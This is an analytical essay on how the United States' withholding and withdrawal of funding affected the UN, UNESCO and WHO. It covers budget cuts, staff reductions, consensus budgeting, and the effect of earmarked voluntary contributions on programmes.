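Some of what followed these refusals to pay had other causes. Spending had begun to slow before the Kassebaum cap took effect. Fromuth's October 1985 article in The Christian Science Monitor put the growth of the current budget at only 1.5% over the previous one. The United States, the Soviet Union and other large contributors had together been pressing for restraint. A year earlier, votes from developing countries had helped pass a decision to reverse the growth of UN salaries.

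The staff cuts are harder to judge because the Secretary-General froze hiring in April 1986, eight months before the resolution and six before the cap. *Funding the U.N.*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from that May, reported $60 million in savings already under way and $177 million in unpaid dues. It also noted that the Soviet Union and its allies had long refused to pay parts of their dues. A secretariat short of cash stops hiring regardless of what its debtors want, so the freeze is good evidence that a shortage of money shrinks an organisation, but weaker evidence that a bargain reformed it.

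The lower ceiling might well have come without withholding, though perhaps later. The United States paid nearly 40% of the regular budget in 1946, more than 31% in 1970 and 25% from the mid-1970s. It negotiated the reduction to 25%, and nobody else had to pay more because East and West Germany joined in 1973. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar suggested in the 1980s that depending so heavily on one member was dangerous, and Lichenstein reports that the eighteen experts nearly agreed on a 15% ceiling. According to Bite, American officials in the mid-1990s were unenthusiastic about a lower regular-budget rate because it would reduce American influence. But by 2000 there was no large new member to cover the difference, and other governments had little reason to pay more unless they got something in return, so the promise of $582 million probably decided the timing.

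The Secretary-General had already set up an inspection office in 1993, while Washington was pressing for better management, but it was weaker than the inspector general's office that followed. By withholding dues, Congress probably got a more independent office, and got it sooner than it otherwise would have. Bite reports that some observers still found the new office's work too limited and too slow.

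Consensus budgeting is the change that withholding most plausibly won. The Assembly had voted on its budgets every year since 1947, and the majority had no obvious reason to give up an advantage it had used for decades. It gave up that advantage sixteen months after Kassebaum's amendment, in the middle of a cash crisis. According to the UN's history, the aim was to secure the support of the large payers, who had little chance of winning a vote. The Soviet Union also wanted tighter control of spending, which added to the American pressure.

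### Accountability or default

Defenders of withholding start by arguing that members' voting power doesn't reflect how much they pay. In 1986 fifteen members paid close to 80% of the UN budget, while eighty members, a majority of the General Assembly, together paid less than 1%, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* (1986). Decades later, the think tank's *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments* made the same complaint, calculating that countries paying less than 1.3% of the budget could in theory pass it against the wishes of all the rest. A government that is always outvoted on how much it owes has few ways other than withholding to influence the majority.

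The legal part of the defence relies on a precedent from 1965, when the Assembly let the Soviet Union and France keep their votes. The foundation's 1986 paper argues that the Assembly thereby accepted a right to withhold, because what states do can change what a treaty means. It quotes Thomas Franck, a law professor and former UN official, who wrote that the obligation to pay "died on the floor of the Assembly in 1965". It also cites Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the judges in 1962, who worried that the Assembly could vote for enormous spending and force dissenting states to pay for it. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, took a milder view in 1983, calling the duty to pay "real, substantial, and serious" but not absolute.

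This argument has several weaknesses. Failing to punish a breach does not abolish the duty to pay, and Resolution 41/213, which the United States strongly supported, reaffirmed that members must pay "promptly and in full". Fitzmaurice had doubts about the reasoning of the 1962 opinion but did not dissent from it. The Soviet Union and France objected to two military operations that they held were unlawful, whereas Kassebaum's cap applied to the whole budget, including work the United States had voted for. The foundation's argument that American courts let Congress override a treaty is stronger, but it covers only what is legal inside the United States.

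Opponents also object that withholding rewards the country that defaults. In 2001, members that had paid in full had to accept a larger share of the budget so that the United States, the largest debtor, could have its share cut. Governments had earlier stopped contributing to a UN account for cash emergencies because they felt they were subsidising the American shortfall. Other large contributors could also conclude that withholding works, and China's share of the budget is now close to the American one.

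The case for withholding as a form of accountability was strongest before 1986, when large contributors had no effective say over the budget. Since 1988 the United States has been able to object to a budget before the Assembly adopts it, and as Bite observed, a government that lets a budget pass should be willing to pay for it. Most of what the United States owes to the regular budget, including the $1.31 billion outstanding in September 2026, comes from budgets adopted under the procedure it had demanded.

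## A funding cut-off written into law: UNESCO

Two American laws, passed in 1990 and 1994, bar American money to any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. Unlike Kassebaum's amendment, they allow no negotiation. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in October 2011, it lost its American funding, which made up more than a fifth of its dues.

The 1990 law, reprinted in the United States Code, denies all funds to the UN or any of its specialised agencies that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) "the same standing as member states". Specialised agencies, such as UNESCO, have their own members and budgets. The 1994 law extends the ban to any UN affiliate that admits a group as a state when the group lacks "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization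 (UNESCO)*.

Neither law lets the president make an exception. Congress could have left the decision to the president, as the 1994 law does with its 20% penalty for abandoning consensus budgeting. The 1990 law allows the government to spend the withheld money on other foreign affairs programmes, so the cut-off costs Washington nothing.

The law leaves the president no choice, so the threat is fully credible, but no diplomat can withdraw it after the vote. UNESCO's secretariat had nothing to offer, because only the member states could undo the admission and only Congress could change the law.

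### The vote in October 2011

The PLO applied to join UNESCO in April 1989, ten months before the first law, and UNESCO's governing bodies put off a decision for 22 years. A state outside the UN needs two approvals to join: a recommendation from UNESCO's 58-member Executive Board, then a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, which includes all members. The Board voted 40 to 4 in favour on 5 October 2011, with 14 abstentions. On 31 October the General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions.

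The members knew about the American laws. The Obama administration had objected and warned them before the vote, according to the Heritage Foundation's *No ‘Partial Funding’ for UNESCO* (2014).

The timing made the loss worse, because the United States usually paid each year's UNESCO dues out of its next fiscal year's budget and had paid nothing for 2011 by the end of October. UNESCO had been spending for ten months as if the money would come. It had two months left to deal with the loss of a full year's dues, and it ended the year $72 million short.

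UNESCO's reserve fund held only $30 million, according to Devex. That would cover the missing American dues for about five months, by the formula used above for the UN. Irina Bokova, the Director-General, asked the members to raise the reserve to $65 million, which would have covered about eleven months.

### How the secretariat coped

UNESCO cut its budget for 2012 and 2013 by 29%, from $653 million to $465 million, although the United States owed only 22% of the dues. The extra savings probably went towards the shortfall left in 2011.

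The secretariat reduced spending on staff travel by 73%, on consultants by 70%, and on furniture and equipment by 64%. It abolished just over 40 posts, but many more were vacant in December 2012: 311 of the 1,854 on its regular budget, or 17%. Some would have been vacant anyway, but UNESCO appears to have saved on staff mainly by not hiring.

Because UNESCO kept most of its staff, the cuts fell heavily on programmes. Before the crisis, it had planned to spend $57.7 million a year on education, including almost $32 million on staff. If it had cut that budget by 29% without reducing staff spending, the money left for education work would have fallen from about $25 million to $9 million.

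In March 2012 the Executive Board endorsed a "Road Map" to narrow UNESCO's programmes, cut costs and seek more voluntary contributions, as Globalnyt (2012) reported. Bokova had already opened an emergency fund for donations from governments, foundations and individuals. She said it would pay for core activities, so the donations could partly replace dues. By late 2013 the fund had received $75.1 million, roughly one year of American dues, but the United States had by then missed three years of payments.

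Other members also helped by paying early. By the end of January 2012, they had paid $88.4 million towards that year's dues, compared with $21 million at the same point in 2010, according to an opinion column in Israel National News. The columnist, who was hostile to the admission of Palestine, objected that this only postponed the hard decisions. That is fair, since early payments left less to collect later in the year, but they gave the secretariat several months to decide what to cut.

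In September 2013 Bokova told the Board that UNESCO had "balanced the books" but no longer had the resources for its broad mission. She did not see emergency appeals as a long-term solution.

### Whether the crisis led to reform

Some observers hoped the shortage would force UNESCO to become more efficient. The UK government's *UNESCO 2013 summary assessment* found "reasonable progress", with fewer small activities and a slightly smaller share of spending going to central services despite the large programme cuts.

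Eckhard, Patz and Schmidt were less impressed by the reforms after tracing them from 2011 to 2013 and interviewing UNESCO and national officials. They found that the secretariat and the member states both made major efforts at reform, but did not recognise the budget crisis at the same time or coordinate the changes they wanted, so the results were limited.

*UNESCO*, a book chapter on the organisation's budgeting, provides similar evidence. It found that budget procedures stayed highly routine throughout the crisis. The staff kept the organisation running but had little influence over the substance of the budget, which remained split between separate policy areas. As at the UN in 1986, the shortage of money led more reliably to a smaller organisation than to reform.

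### More voluntary money

UNESCO eventually replaced the lost dues several times over, but with a different kind of money. The table shows its approved two-year budgets in millions of dollars, which Goitsemang (2026) compiled in *Review of management and administration*, a study for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit.

| Budget period | Assessed contributions | Voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
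| 2010–2011 | 653.0 | 462.8 |
| 2012–2013 | 653.0 | 540.8 |
| 2014–2015 | 653.0 | 402.4 |
| 2016–2017 | 667.0 | 392.0 |
| 2018–2019 | 595.2 | 600.2 |
| 2020–2021 | 534.6 | 767.6 |
| 2022–2023 | 534.6 | 886.0 |
| 2024–2025 | 685.4 | 1,089.7 |

The assessed figures for 2012 to 2017 are too high. Eckhard and colleagues point out that because the United States was still a member, UNESCO kept drawing up its official budget as if the American dues would arrive.

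Planned voluntary funding rose at first, then stayed below its 2010–2011 level for four years, and grew strongly only from 2018. During some of its leanest years, UNESCO therefore had little of the replacement income that its leaders later cited.

Donors have tightly earmarked about 85% of UNESCO's voluntary funding. Goitsemang concludes that dependence on voluntary funding "skewed programmatic priorities", and warns that UNESCO could become a "project factory" in which donors' preferences displace the goals its members agreed on. Nearly half of the people who work for UNESCO are on service contracts or consultancies, which he links to project funding. UNESCO's managers reply that donors impose the restrictions, and that managers have limited scope to raise more flexible money.

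Earmarked gifts also cannot fully replace dues, because somebody has to pay for the offices that run the projects. Japan paid for UNESCO to teach Afghan soldiers to read, but the programme depended on UNESCO's field office in Afghanistan and an education institute, both supported by the regular budget. The managers told Goitsemang that donors' project money now also pays for staff and duties that dues should cover.

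### A member without a vote

From 2011 to 2018 the United States belonged to UNESCO but paid it nothing, and its debt to the organization grew by almost $80 million a year. Under UNESCO's constitution, a member loses its vote in the General Conference when it owes more than its dues for the current year and the year before. The United States lost its vote in November 2013, as did Israel, which had also stopped paying.

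The United States could no longer vote on UNESCO's budget or help choose its Director-General, but it kept its seat and vote on the Executive Board. Its Board term ended in 2015, yet it was still on the Board in October 2017, so the other members had evidently re-elected it even though it owed more than any other member.

President Obama twice asked Congress for about $80 million for UNESCO and for the power to waive the laws, and Congress refused. His ambassador to the UN, Susan Rice, told a House subcommittee in March 2012 that the laws were meant as a deterrent and had stopped serving that purpose once Palestine joined. She thought the United States should pay and try to persuade the other members to reverse their decision.

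Supporters of the ban argued that if Congress excused UNESCO, it would give the Palestinians a "green light" to apply to other UN agencies. Representatives Ileana Ros-Lehtinen and Brad Sherman called the ban "vital in successfully derailing attempts" to win recognition through UN agencies, according to Human Rights Voices. On this reasoning, Congress had to keep punishing UNESCO, even though doing so no longer changed anything there, so that other agencies would believe the threat.

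### Did the law deter other agencies?

The threat failed at UNESCO itself, although everyone believed it. The main reason is probably that the money was lost by UNESCO and the people who used its programmes, not by the governments that voted to admit Palestine. A government that cared more about Palestinian statehood than about UNESCO's budget had little reason to vote no.

The law may partly explain the 52 abstentions, though some of those governments may have shared the American view that statehood should come from negotiations with Israel. Abstaining did not help Washington much. With 107 votes in favour, opponents needed 54 votes to block the admission, so 40 of the 52 abstainers would have had to vote no.

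A year later, in November 2012, the UN General Assembly made Palestine a "non-member observer state" by 138 votes to 9, with 41 abstentions. This change did not trigger the ban, and observers cannot vote in the Assembly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some might see the vote as evidence that the ban does not deter governments, but governments that wanted to help the Palestinians without costing the UN its American dues would have done much the same.

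Palestine still does not have full UN membership. New members need Security Council approval, and the United States vetoed Palestine's request in April 2024, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported. Some experts think the funding laws are part of the reason, but the veto is a simpler explanation.

The specialised agencies are a better test, because the United States has no veto there. Palestine joined the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2018, but the United States had left that agency in the 1990s and had no dues to withhold. This is consistent with the idea that the law deters governments from admitting Palestine to agencies that depend on American money. But it is only one case, and without testimony from governments that held back because of the law, deterrence is only a plausible explanation.

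The ban may also apply to a status short of full membership. During Biden's presidency, when the General Assembly was considering a further upgrade of Palestinian status, Aitken reported warnings in *US law could force Biden to pull UN funding* that the vote could end US funding for the UN itself. The ban's wording, "the same standing as member states", leaves room for that argument, and an administration that wanted to stop paying the UN could try to use it.

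### Leaving, returning and leaving again

The United States had left UNESCO once before, in December 1984, after giving a year's notice. It complained of hostility to Israel, threats to press freedom, rising budgets and bad management. The secretariat and the members could address most of these complaints. While the United States was away, UNESCO held its budget down, cut staff and set up an internal oversight office. President George W. Bush announced in 2002 that UNESCO had reformed, and the United States rejoined in October 2003. Throughout its absence, it had continued to give voluntary money to selected programmes, which let it choose what to fund without owing dues.

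The funding ban, which was intended to keep Palestine out of UN agencies, contributed to the second US departure from UNESCO. By October 2017 the United States owed more than $550 million, and the State Department named "mounting arrears" as one reason for leaving, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017). The department also cited the need for reform and what it called anti-Israel bias. The exit took effect at the end of 2018 and stopped the debt from growing.

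Congress finally made an exception in December 2022, as part of a $1.7 trillion spending law, according to Global Issues' *United States commits to rejoin UN cultural agency* (2023). The version the House proposed that July required the president to certify that a return would help to "counter Chinese influence" or serve other national interests. The exception would end if the Palestinians gained full membership of the UN or another of its agencies, according to Jewish Insider's *House Appropriations bill opens door for UNESCO reentry* (2022). This partly answered the "green light" objection, since the United States could pay UNESCO while still threatening to cut off funding to other UN agencies.

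UNESCO's members voted on 30 June 2023 to readmit the United States. Sutton (2023), in *Unesco members vote overwhelmingly—but not unanimously—to readmit the United States*, reports that 132 of the 142 members that took part were in favour. The United States rejoined on 10 July and was to pay $619 million in dues it had left unpaid while a member. Kontorovich (2025), in *Trump Doesn’t Have To Quit UNESCO Again Because We Never Lawfully Rejoined*, argues that Biden needed new authority from Congress to rejoin and never got it.

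The United States had been back in UNESCO for two years when the Trump administration gave notice on 22 July 2025. The White House objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its work on the UN's development goals and, again, the admission of Palestine. The United States remains a full member until the exit takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Goitsemang's 2026 review still gives December 2026 as the date, so as of early December the United States has less than a month of membership left.

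The United States may not be able to pay for the final fifteen months. The exception to the 1990 law's ban on payment was to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it, according to USA Art News.

### How much UNESCO now depends on American money

When the United States gave notice of its withdrawal, Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, said that UNESCO was "better protected in financial terms" and that the American share of its budget was down to 8%, as reported in UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The figure is correct, since the United States owes about $75 million a year and UNESCO's planned income from all sources averaged about $944 million a year in 2024 and 2025.

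This 8% is a share of dues and voluntary money together, so it is not comparable with the 22% that UNESCO lost in 2011, which was a share of dues alone. The American share of dues is still 22%. As a share of dues and voluntary money together, American dues fell from about 13% in 2010–2011 to 8%. Most of the other income is also tied to particular projects. If one counts only dues and the voluntary money that donors have not tightly earmarked, the American share is about 18%.

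UNESCO's regular budget will probably fall by the full American contribution. When the United States returned, the budget rose from $534.6 million to $685.4 million, and the increase equalled the American share of 22% of the new total. The other members' combined bill therefore stayed the same. To make up the loss now, they would have to agree to pay more than they did then.

UNESCO has had much more warning this time. The National (2025) reported that it had seventeen months to prepare for the exit and was not considering layoffs in July 2025, although Azoulay expected "inevitably reduced resources". Goitsemang, however, expects the exit to destabilise the budget. In 2024, thirteen years after the first cut-off, UNESCO's internal auditors found that the secretariat was still giving the Executive Board budgets that did not match expected income, with no alternative plan in case the money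 did not arrive.

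## When the largest funder leaves: WHO after the US withdrawal

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had much less time than UNESCO to prepare for losing American money. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The United States had to give a year's notice, but it paid no dues during that year and immediately ended several voluntary funding agreements, so WHO lost the money about a year before the withdrawal took effect. The United States had supplied around 18% of WHO's funding, according to *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today.

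### An organisation without an exit clause

WHO's constitution has no provision for a member to withdraw. Its drafters left one out on purpose because they wanted every country to take part in controlling disease, as WHO's principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, explained to Michigan Public (2026).

The United States is the only exception. When Congress approved American membership in June 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the country's financial obligations "shall be met in full for the organization's current fiscal year". *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that WHO accepted this condition.

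Trump had already given notice in July 2020, but President Biden retracted it before the one-year notice period ended. In his order *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump blamed WHO for mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform and bowing to political pressure from member states. He also complained that China paid nearly 90% less than the United States, which can only be true if voluntary contributions are included. On the UN's scale, which WHO follows closely, China's share of dues was then 15.25% and the American share 22%.

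The notice expired on 22 January 2026, and the US health department, HHS, declared the exit complete. The United States still owed $130.3 million for 2024, which the Biden administration had not paid, and the same amount for 2025. Some later reports put the total closer to $280 million.

ABC News (2026) reported that a senior American official argued that WHO's constitution does not oblige the United States to pay. But the payment condition comes from Congress's own resolution, so the constitution's silence does not settle whether the United States must pay. The phrase "current fiscal year" is less clear. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reports that WHO has noted the phrase could include some or all of 2026. Washington could equally argue that it excludes 2024. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in health law, told Fortune (2026) that Trump could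 not withdraw without an act of Congress.

WHO's members were reluctant to take a position on the US withdrawal. When the 34-member Executive Board met in February 2026, Israel was the only member to speak about it, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). China, which was not on the Board, objected that members cannot "enter or exit at their will".

In May a committee of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all WHO members, agreed without debate to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if the country's debt remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, said this meant that WHO still regarded the United States as a member, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. If it is still a member, the United States also owes dues for 2026.

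A government that says it has left has little reason to care about its vote, so the sanction puts even less pressure on Washington than Article 19 does at the UN. The decision may matter more if a later president wants to return. Seven Soviet-bloc countries announced their withdrawal in 1949 and 1950, but WHO treated them as inactive members and later let them resume after paying a fraction of their dues. The United States could return the same way, and WHO might again have to accept partial payment.

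### Lost dues and lost gifts

In the 2024–2025 budget, the withdrawal cost WHO about as much in dues as in voluntary money. WHO lowered the dues it expected from $1,148 million to $887 million, according to its *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). It also lost $259 million in unspent American voluntary contributions.

Over a longer period, the loss of voluntary money is much larger. HHS says that US voluntary contributions averaged about $570 million a year in recent years, compared with $111 million in dues. The voluntary figure for 2024–2025 was probably lower. Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Withdraws from WHO, Executive Board Pauses Approval of New Resolutions* put the US total for those two years at nearly $1 billion, including more than $260 million in dues, which leaves at most $370 million a year in voluntary contributions.

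The missing dues were nevertheless a serious problem for the payroll, because WHO relies on flexible money to pay its staff. In March 2025 it had or expected 96% of the money for its base budget, which covers its regular health programmes and administration, and was only $210 million short. Yet it forecast a $317 million shortfall in salaries for existing staff, half of it at headquarters in Geneva. The main reason was that donors had earmarked most of the available money.

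WHO asked its members to let it use programme funds for salaries and severance pay, and warned that it might otherwise become insolvent, according to Devex's *WHA78 special edition*. It hoped to repay the programmes once the United States paid its dues.

### The programmes that lost American money

Of the $259 million in cancelled gifts, $125.4 million was for base programmes, $100 million for emergency operations, $32.6 million for polio eradication and about $1 million for special programmes, mainly research. Emergency operations and polio eradication together accounted for slightly more than half of the cancelled money.

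Each had raised about 160% of its approved budget by March 2025, but that did not mean both could afford it. The approved $1 billion for emergencies was only an advance estimate. As wars and outbreaks continued, WHO had raised the allocation to $2.76 billion, and the $1.58 billion it had in hand covered just 57% of that.

Within the base budget, preparing for and responding to health emergencies was again the least well-funded area. WHO had or expected 62% of the money it needed for this work, compared with 108% for universal health coverage, which attracts many earmarked gifts. The withdrawal cannot be the main reason for this difference, because the figure for emergencies was even lower, at 52%, in September 2024, before the withdrawal.

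### How WHO cut its budget and staff

WHO proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–2027. Its Executive Board reduced this to $4.9 billion in February 2025, and the Assembly approved $4.2 billion in May. The approved budget was 21% below the proposal, which is the cut news reports usually cite, and about 15% below the $4.97 billion that members had approved for 2024–2025. WHO (2025) called the $5.3 billion "originally approved", but WHO's daily report from the Assembly described it as the initial figure presented to the Board.

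Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told members that WHO would cut its headquarters from 76 departments to 34, according to Devex's *WHO to slash senior leadership and departments to about half*. A later account by Think Global Health gives 67 and 36, perhaps because the plan changed or WHO counted its departments differently. By either count, WHO cut about half of them. RTÉ reported that the senior leadership team would shrink from 14 people to seven.

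The best-known staffing figure comes from WHO's presentation to member states in November 2025, which Reuters reported. WHO expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 staff, or 25%, between January 2025 and June 2026. *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026* (Fletcher, 2025) attributes 1,089 of these departures to retirement and other attrition, and the other 1,282 to abolished posts. WHO also planned to fill some vacancies and projected a total of about 7,360 staff. That is a net loss of 22%, the figure a WHO spokesman gave Reuters.

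A count from Africa suggests that WHO largely made the cuts it had projected. The regional workforce fell from 2,540 in January 2025 to 1,948 in July 2026, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Delivering for impact*. This 23% drop is close to the 25% that WHO had forecast for the region.

The staff figures leave out consultants and other people on non-staff contracts, who filled the equivalent of more than 8,000 full-time positions in 2024. Fletcher reports that WHO gave its members no projection of how many it would keep. Staff representatives wanted it to cut consultancies before permanent jobs, and general assemblies of the headquarters staff association passed a motion of no confidence in the process. Without a count of consultants, nobody outside WHO can tell how much its total workforce shrank. If it replaced some permanent staff with consultants, it may have saved less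 than the drop in staff numbers suggests.

### The rise in other members' dues

On 20 May 2025 the Assembly raised assessed contributions by 20%. The increase was only partly a response to the American exit, because members had agreed in 2022 to raise contributions in stages.

The 20% rise should bring in about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. That is a fifth of the dues WHO expected from members other than the United States, so the estimate seems to assume that the United States will not pay. The rise would bring the other members' dues to about $530 million a year, still less than the $574 million WHO expected from all members before the withdrawal.

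The table compares the yearly losses with the two main replacements. It spreads China's pledge of $500 million evenly over five years.

| Source of money | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Lost American dues | 130 |
| Lost American voluntary money | 370 to 570 |
| Extra dues from the 20% rise | 90 |
| China's pledge | 100 |

Even if all the new money arrived, it would replace well under half of what the United States gave. The last two rows overlap because China's pledge includes its own higher dues.

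Other governments have not made up the rest. Switzerland pledged $80 million in May 2025, Sweden $13.5 million and Qatar $6 million. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany planned further cuts to global health spending in its 2027 draft budget, with only a slight rise in its WHO dues. Some members also pay late. Think Global Health noted that 46 countries besides the United States had not paid their 2025 dues by the end of the year.

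WHO narrowed the gap in its 2026–2027 budget from $1.7 billion in May 2025 to $1.06 billion that November. It was also negotiating or expecting another $1.1 billion, which would have closed the gap if all of it had arrived.

### China's pledge and its share of the dues

Chinese vice-premier Liu Guozhong announced the $500 million at the Assembly on the day it raised the dues. China's mission in Geneva later explained that the sum combined increased dues, voluntary contributions and projects paid for through a Chinese development fund, but it did not give the amount for each. Seventeen months later, China had published no running total of what it had paid, according to *一毛未付？* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times. WHO's records do not link payments to the pledge, so it is unclear how much of the money has arrived.

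About half of China's $500 million pledge may be money it would owe anyway. If WHO's new scale of assessments matches the UN's current one, China's share rose from 15.25% to about 20% while total dues grew by a fifth. Its dues would then rise from about $88 million a year to $138 million, adding about $250 million over five years.

The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China has replaced the United States as the largest assessed contributor, although its voluntary donations were still low in 2025. On the same assumption about the scale, China would supply about a quarter of the dues WHO can expect, slightly more than the American share before the withdrawal. WHO would then be as exposed to a missed Chinese payment as it was to an American one, and China has paid its UN dues late.

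China is much less important to WHO's total income. Its dues and the rest of its pledge would total less than $200 million a year, or about 6% of WHO's 2025 revenue of $3.1 billion. The United States used to supply three times that share. Dues also give China little control over which programmes WHO runs, so it may gain more influence through appointments. It has nominated Song Li, a Chinese public health official, to succeed Tedros in 2027.

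WHO has lost its dominant funder, and for now it has a smaller budget and still relies on a few others. Its ten largest contributors supplied 57% of the money available for 2024–2025, even after WHO excluded the unpaid American dues.

### Whether WHO is still in crisis

On 2 September 2026 Tedros told journalists in Geneva that WHO was "not in crisis", had balanced its budget after the American exit and would not make a second wave of cuts, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). A month later, four candidates for his job called for major changes to the organisation, according to Arete News's *WHO leadership contenders urge major reform as fiscal crisis deepens* (2026).

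Tedros may well be right that WHO is no longer close to insolvency, since it has cut its spending to fit a lower income. But a balanced budget doesn't mean it can do the same work. He had acknowledged this when he announced the job cuts, saying that a smaller workforce meant "reducing the scale and scope of our work".

WHO has given up some work altogether. It stopped leading certain clinical trial platforms, including some for tuberculosis, and handed over logistics work that helped more countries manufacture health products. It said these decisions would let it concentrate on its core duties and avoid duplicating other agencies' work. Some of them may be sensible, and critics had long asked for a narrower programme.

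The losses in Africa are harder to describe as better focus. The region's base budget fell by 13%, from $1.31 billion to $1.14 billion, and its regional office acknowledges that this affected the technical support country offices could give. The office also reports that $662 million of the new budget was still unfunded. That is more than half of the region's budget and about 60% of WHO's total funding gap of roughly $1.1 billion, although Africa accounts for only 27% of WHO's base budget.

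WHO also has less money for emergency work. By December 2025 support for its contingency fund, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, had fallen by more than 30% in a year. On 17 May 2026 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda became an international public health emergency. At a Board meeting eight days later, the United Kingdom said it was concerned that WHO's emergency programme did not have enough resources. This does not prove that the cuts delayed the Ebola response, but that response is a better test of WHO's capacity than whether its accounts balance.

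### WHO's dealings with Washington

Before the exit, WHO tried to persuade the United States to stay. In February 2025 Tedros defended WHO's recent reforms but said he would welcome American suggestions for more, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV. He continued to appeal in public and in private over the following year.

WHO's tone was firmer by January 2026. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused it of having "tarnished and trashed" what America had done for it, WHO replied that "the reverse is true". Tedros's report to the Board set out the legal case that the United States had to pay before it could leave. But the secretariat left the final decision to the member states, so it did not have to reject the withdrawal itself.

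Some technical contact remained. US government scientists took part in WHO's 2025 consultation on the composition of the flu vaccine, and a senior US health official said such limited cooperation might continue in 2026.

WHO's restructuring responded to some American complaints about bureaucracy, but the loss of money explains it at least as well, as with the UN's hiring freeze in 1986. These exchanges do not show WHO changing its health advice to keep American money or win it back. WHO also had less to lose by arguing publicly over the debt when it did, because it had stopped counting on the unpaid dues almost a year earlier.

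## How earmarked money directs an organisation's work: WHO

In May 2026 Tedros told members that he expected WHO to raise 90% of its base budget for 2026–2027, but that earmarks still left "pockets of poverty" in many areas (WHO, 2026). In February he had named three of them, according to UN News: preparing for emergencies, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and climate resilience. Members had approved all of this work, and no governing body had voted to drop it.

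Earmarking can redirect an organisation's work while its official programme stays the same. The World Health Assembly adopts a two-year programme, but dues cover only part of the cost. Each donor chooses what to support and signs an agreement with the secretariat. The secretariat fills the gaps with its flexible money, and when that runs out, the work that is still unfunded shrinks or stops.

Suppose members adopt a budget of 100, divided into four parts.

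| Part of the programme | Budget | Earmarked gifts | Dues | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Hospitals | 20 | 19 | 0 | 95% |
| Emergency preparedness | 15 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| Administration | 15 | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 21 | 90% |

The organisation has 90 of the 100 it budgeted, but emergency preparedness has only 40% of its budget of 15. Donors rarely want to pay for administration, so dues cover that first, which leaves 6 for emergency preparedness. If all 90 were flexible, the secretariat could fund every part of the budget at 90%, and emergency preparedness would get 13.5. Two-thirds of the difference is earmarked for the vaccine programme, and staff cannot move it.

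An earmark changes an organisation's spending only if it exceeds what the organisation would have spent on that purpose anyway. A gift of 40 for vaccines would have changed nothing here, since the secretariat would have spent at least that much on them. The more flexible money an organisation has, the more easily it can offset its donors' choices.

WHO's own figures for March 2025 are much like those in the example. It had 92% of its base budget in hand, but work on protecting people from ruinous medical bills had only 44% of its budget. In Africa, that work had only 17%. Work on access to medicines and vaccines had 112% of its budget. These figures leave out about $340 million that WHO had not yet assigned. Including it would have narrowed the gaps slightly. Headquarters had 120% of its approved budget but still accounted for half of WHO's expected salary shortfall.

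By the end of 2025 WHO had raised 96% of the base budget but spent only 85% of that budget, leaving about $535 million unspent. WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results attributes the unspent money to earmarks, money in the wrong places and the organisation's own savings measures.

It is harder to show that the underfunded work went badly. WHO's work on preparing countries for emergencies had half its budget in March 2025, yet it met 86% of its targets for the two years. Work on access to essential health services had 111% of its budget and met 47% of its targets. WHO sets these targets itself and some are much harder than others, so the comparison is weak evidence, but a funding gap clearly does not directly measure lost results.

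Earmarks also change how staff spend their time. WHO signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions to its programme in 2021. A unit without enough flexible money has to find a donor, and its proposal is more likely to succeed if it matches what the donor wants. Staff whose contracts end with the grant have a personal reason to keep that donor happy. The problem can extend well beyond one unit. In 2017, members noted "with great concern" how much WHO relied on money from the polio eradication campaign, which is supposed to end.

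### How dues became a small part of WHO's income

In the 1970s dues supplied three-quarters of WHO's revenue. In the early 1980s the Assembly limited increases in dues to inflation, and in 1993 it ended those increases too. By then voluntary money had already overtaken dues, according to *Flexibly funding WHO* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023), a study of the organisation's income from 2010 to 2021.

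WHO has said that dues make up 16% of its budget, while Iwunna and colleagues put the share at 12% for 2020–2021. The figures seem to differ because WHO divides dues by the approved budget, while Iwunna and colleagues divide them by the money WHO received. The Assembly approved $5.8 billion for those two years, but WHO eventually received $8 billion, largely because of the pandemic.

Dues remained a small share of WHO's funding after the pandemic. In 2024–2025 they were about 11% of the $7.8 billion WHO raised, and would have been about 14% if the United States had paid its dues.

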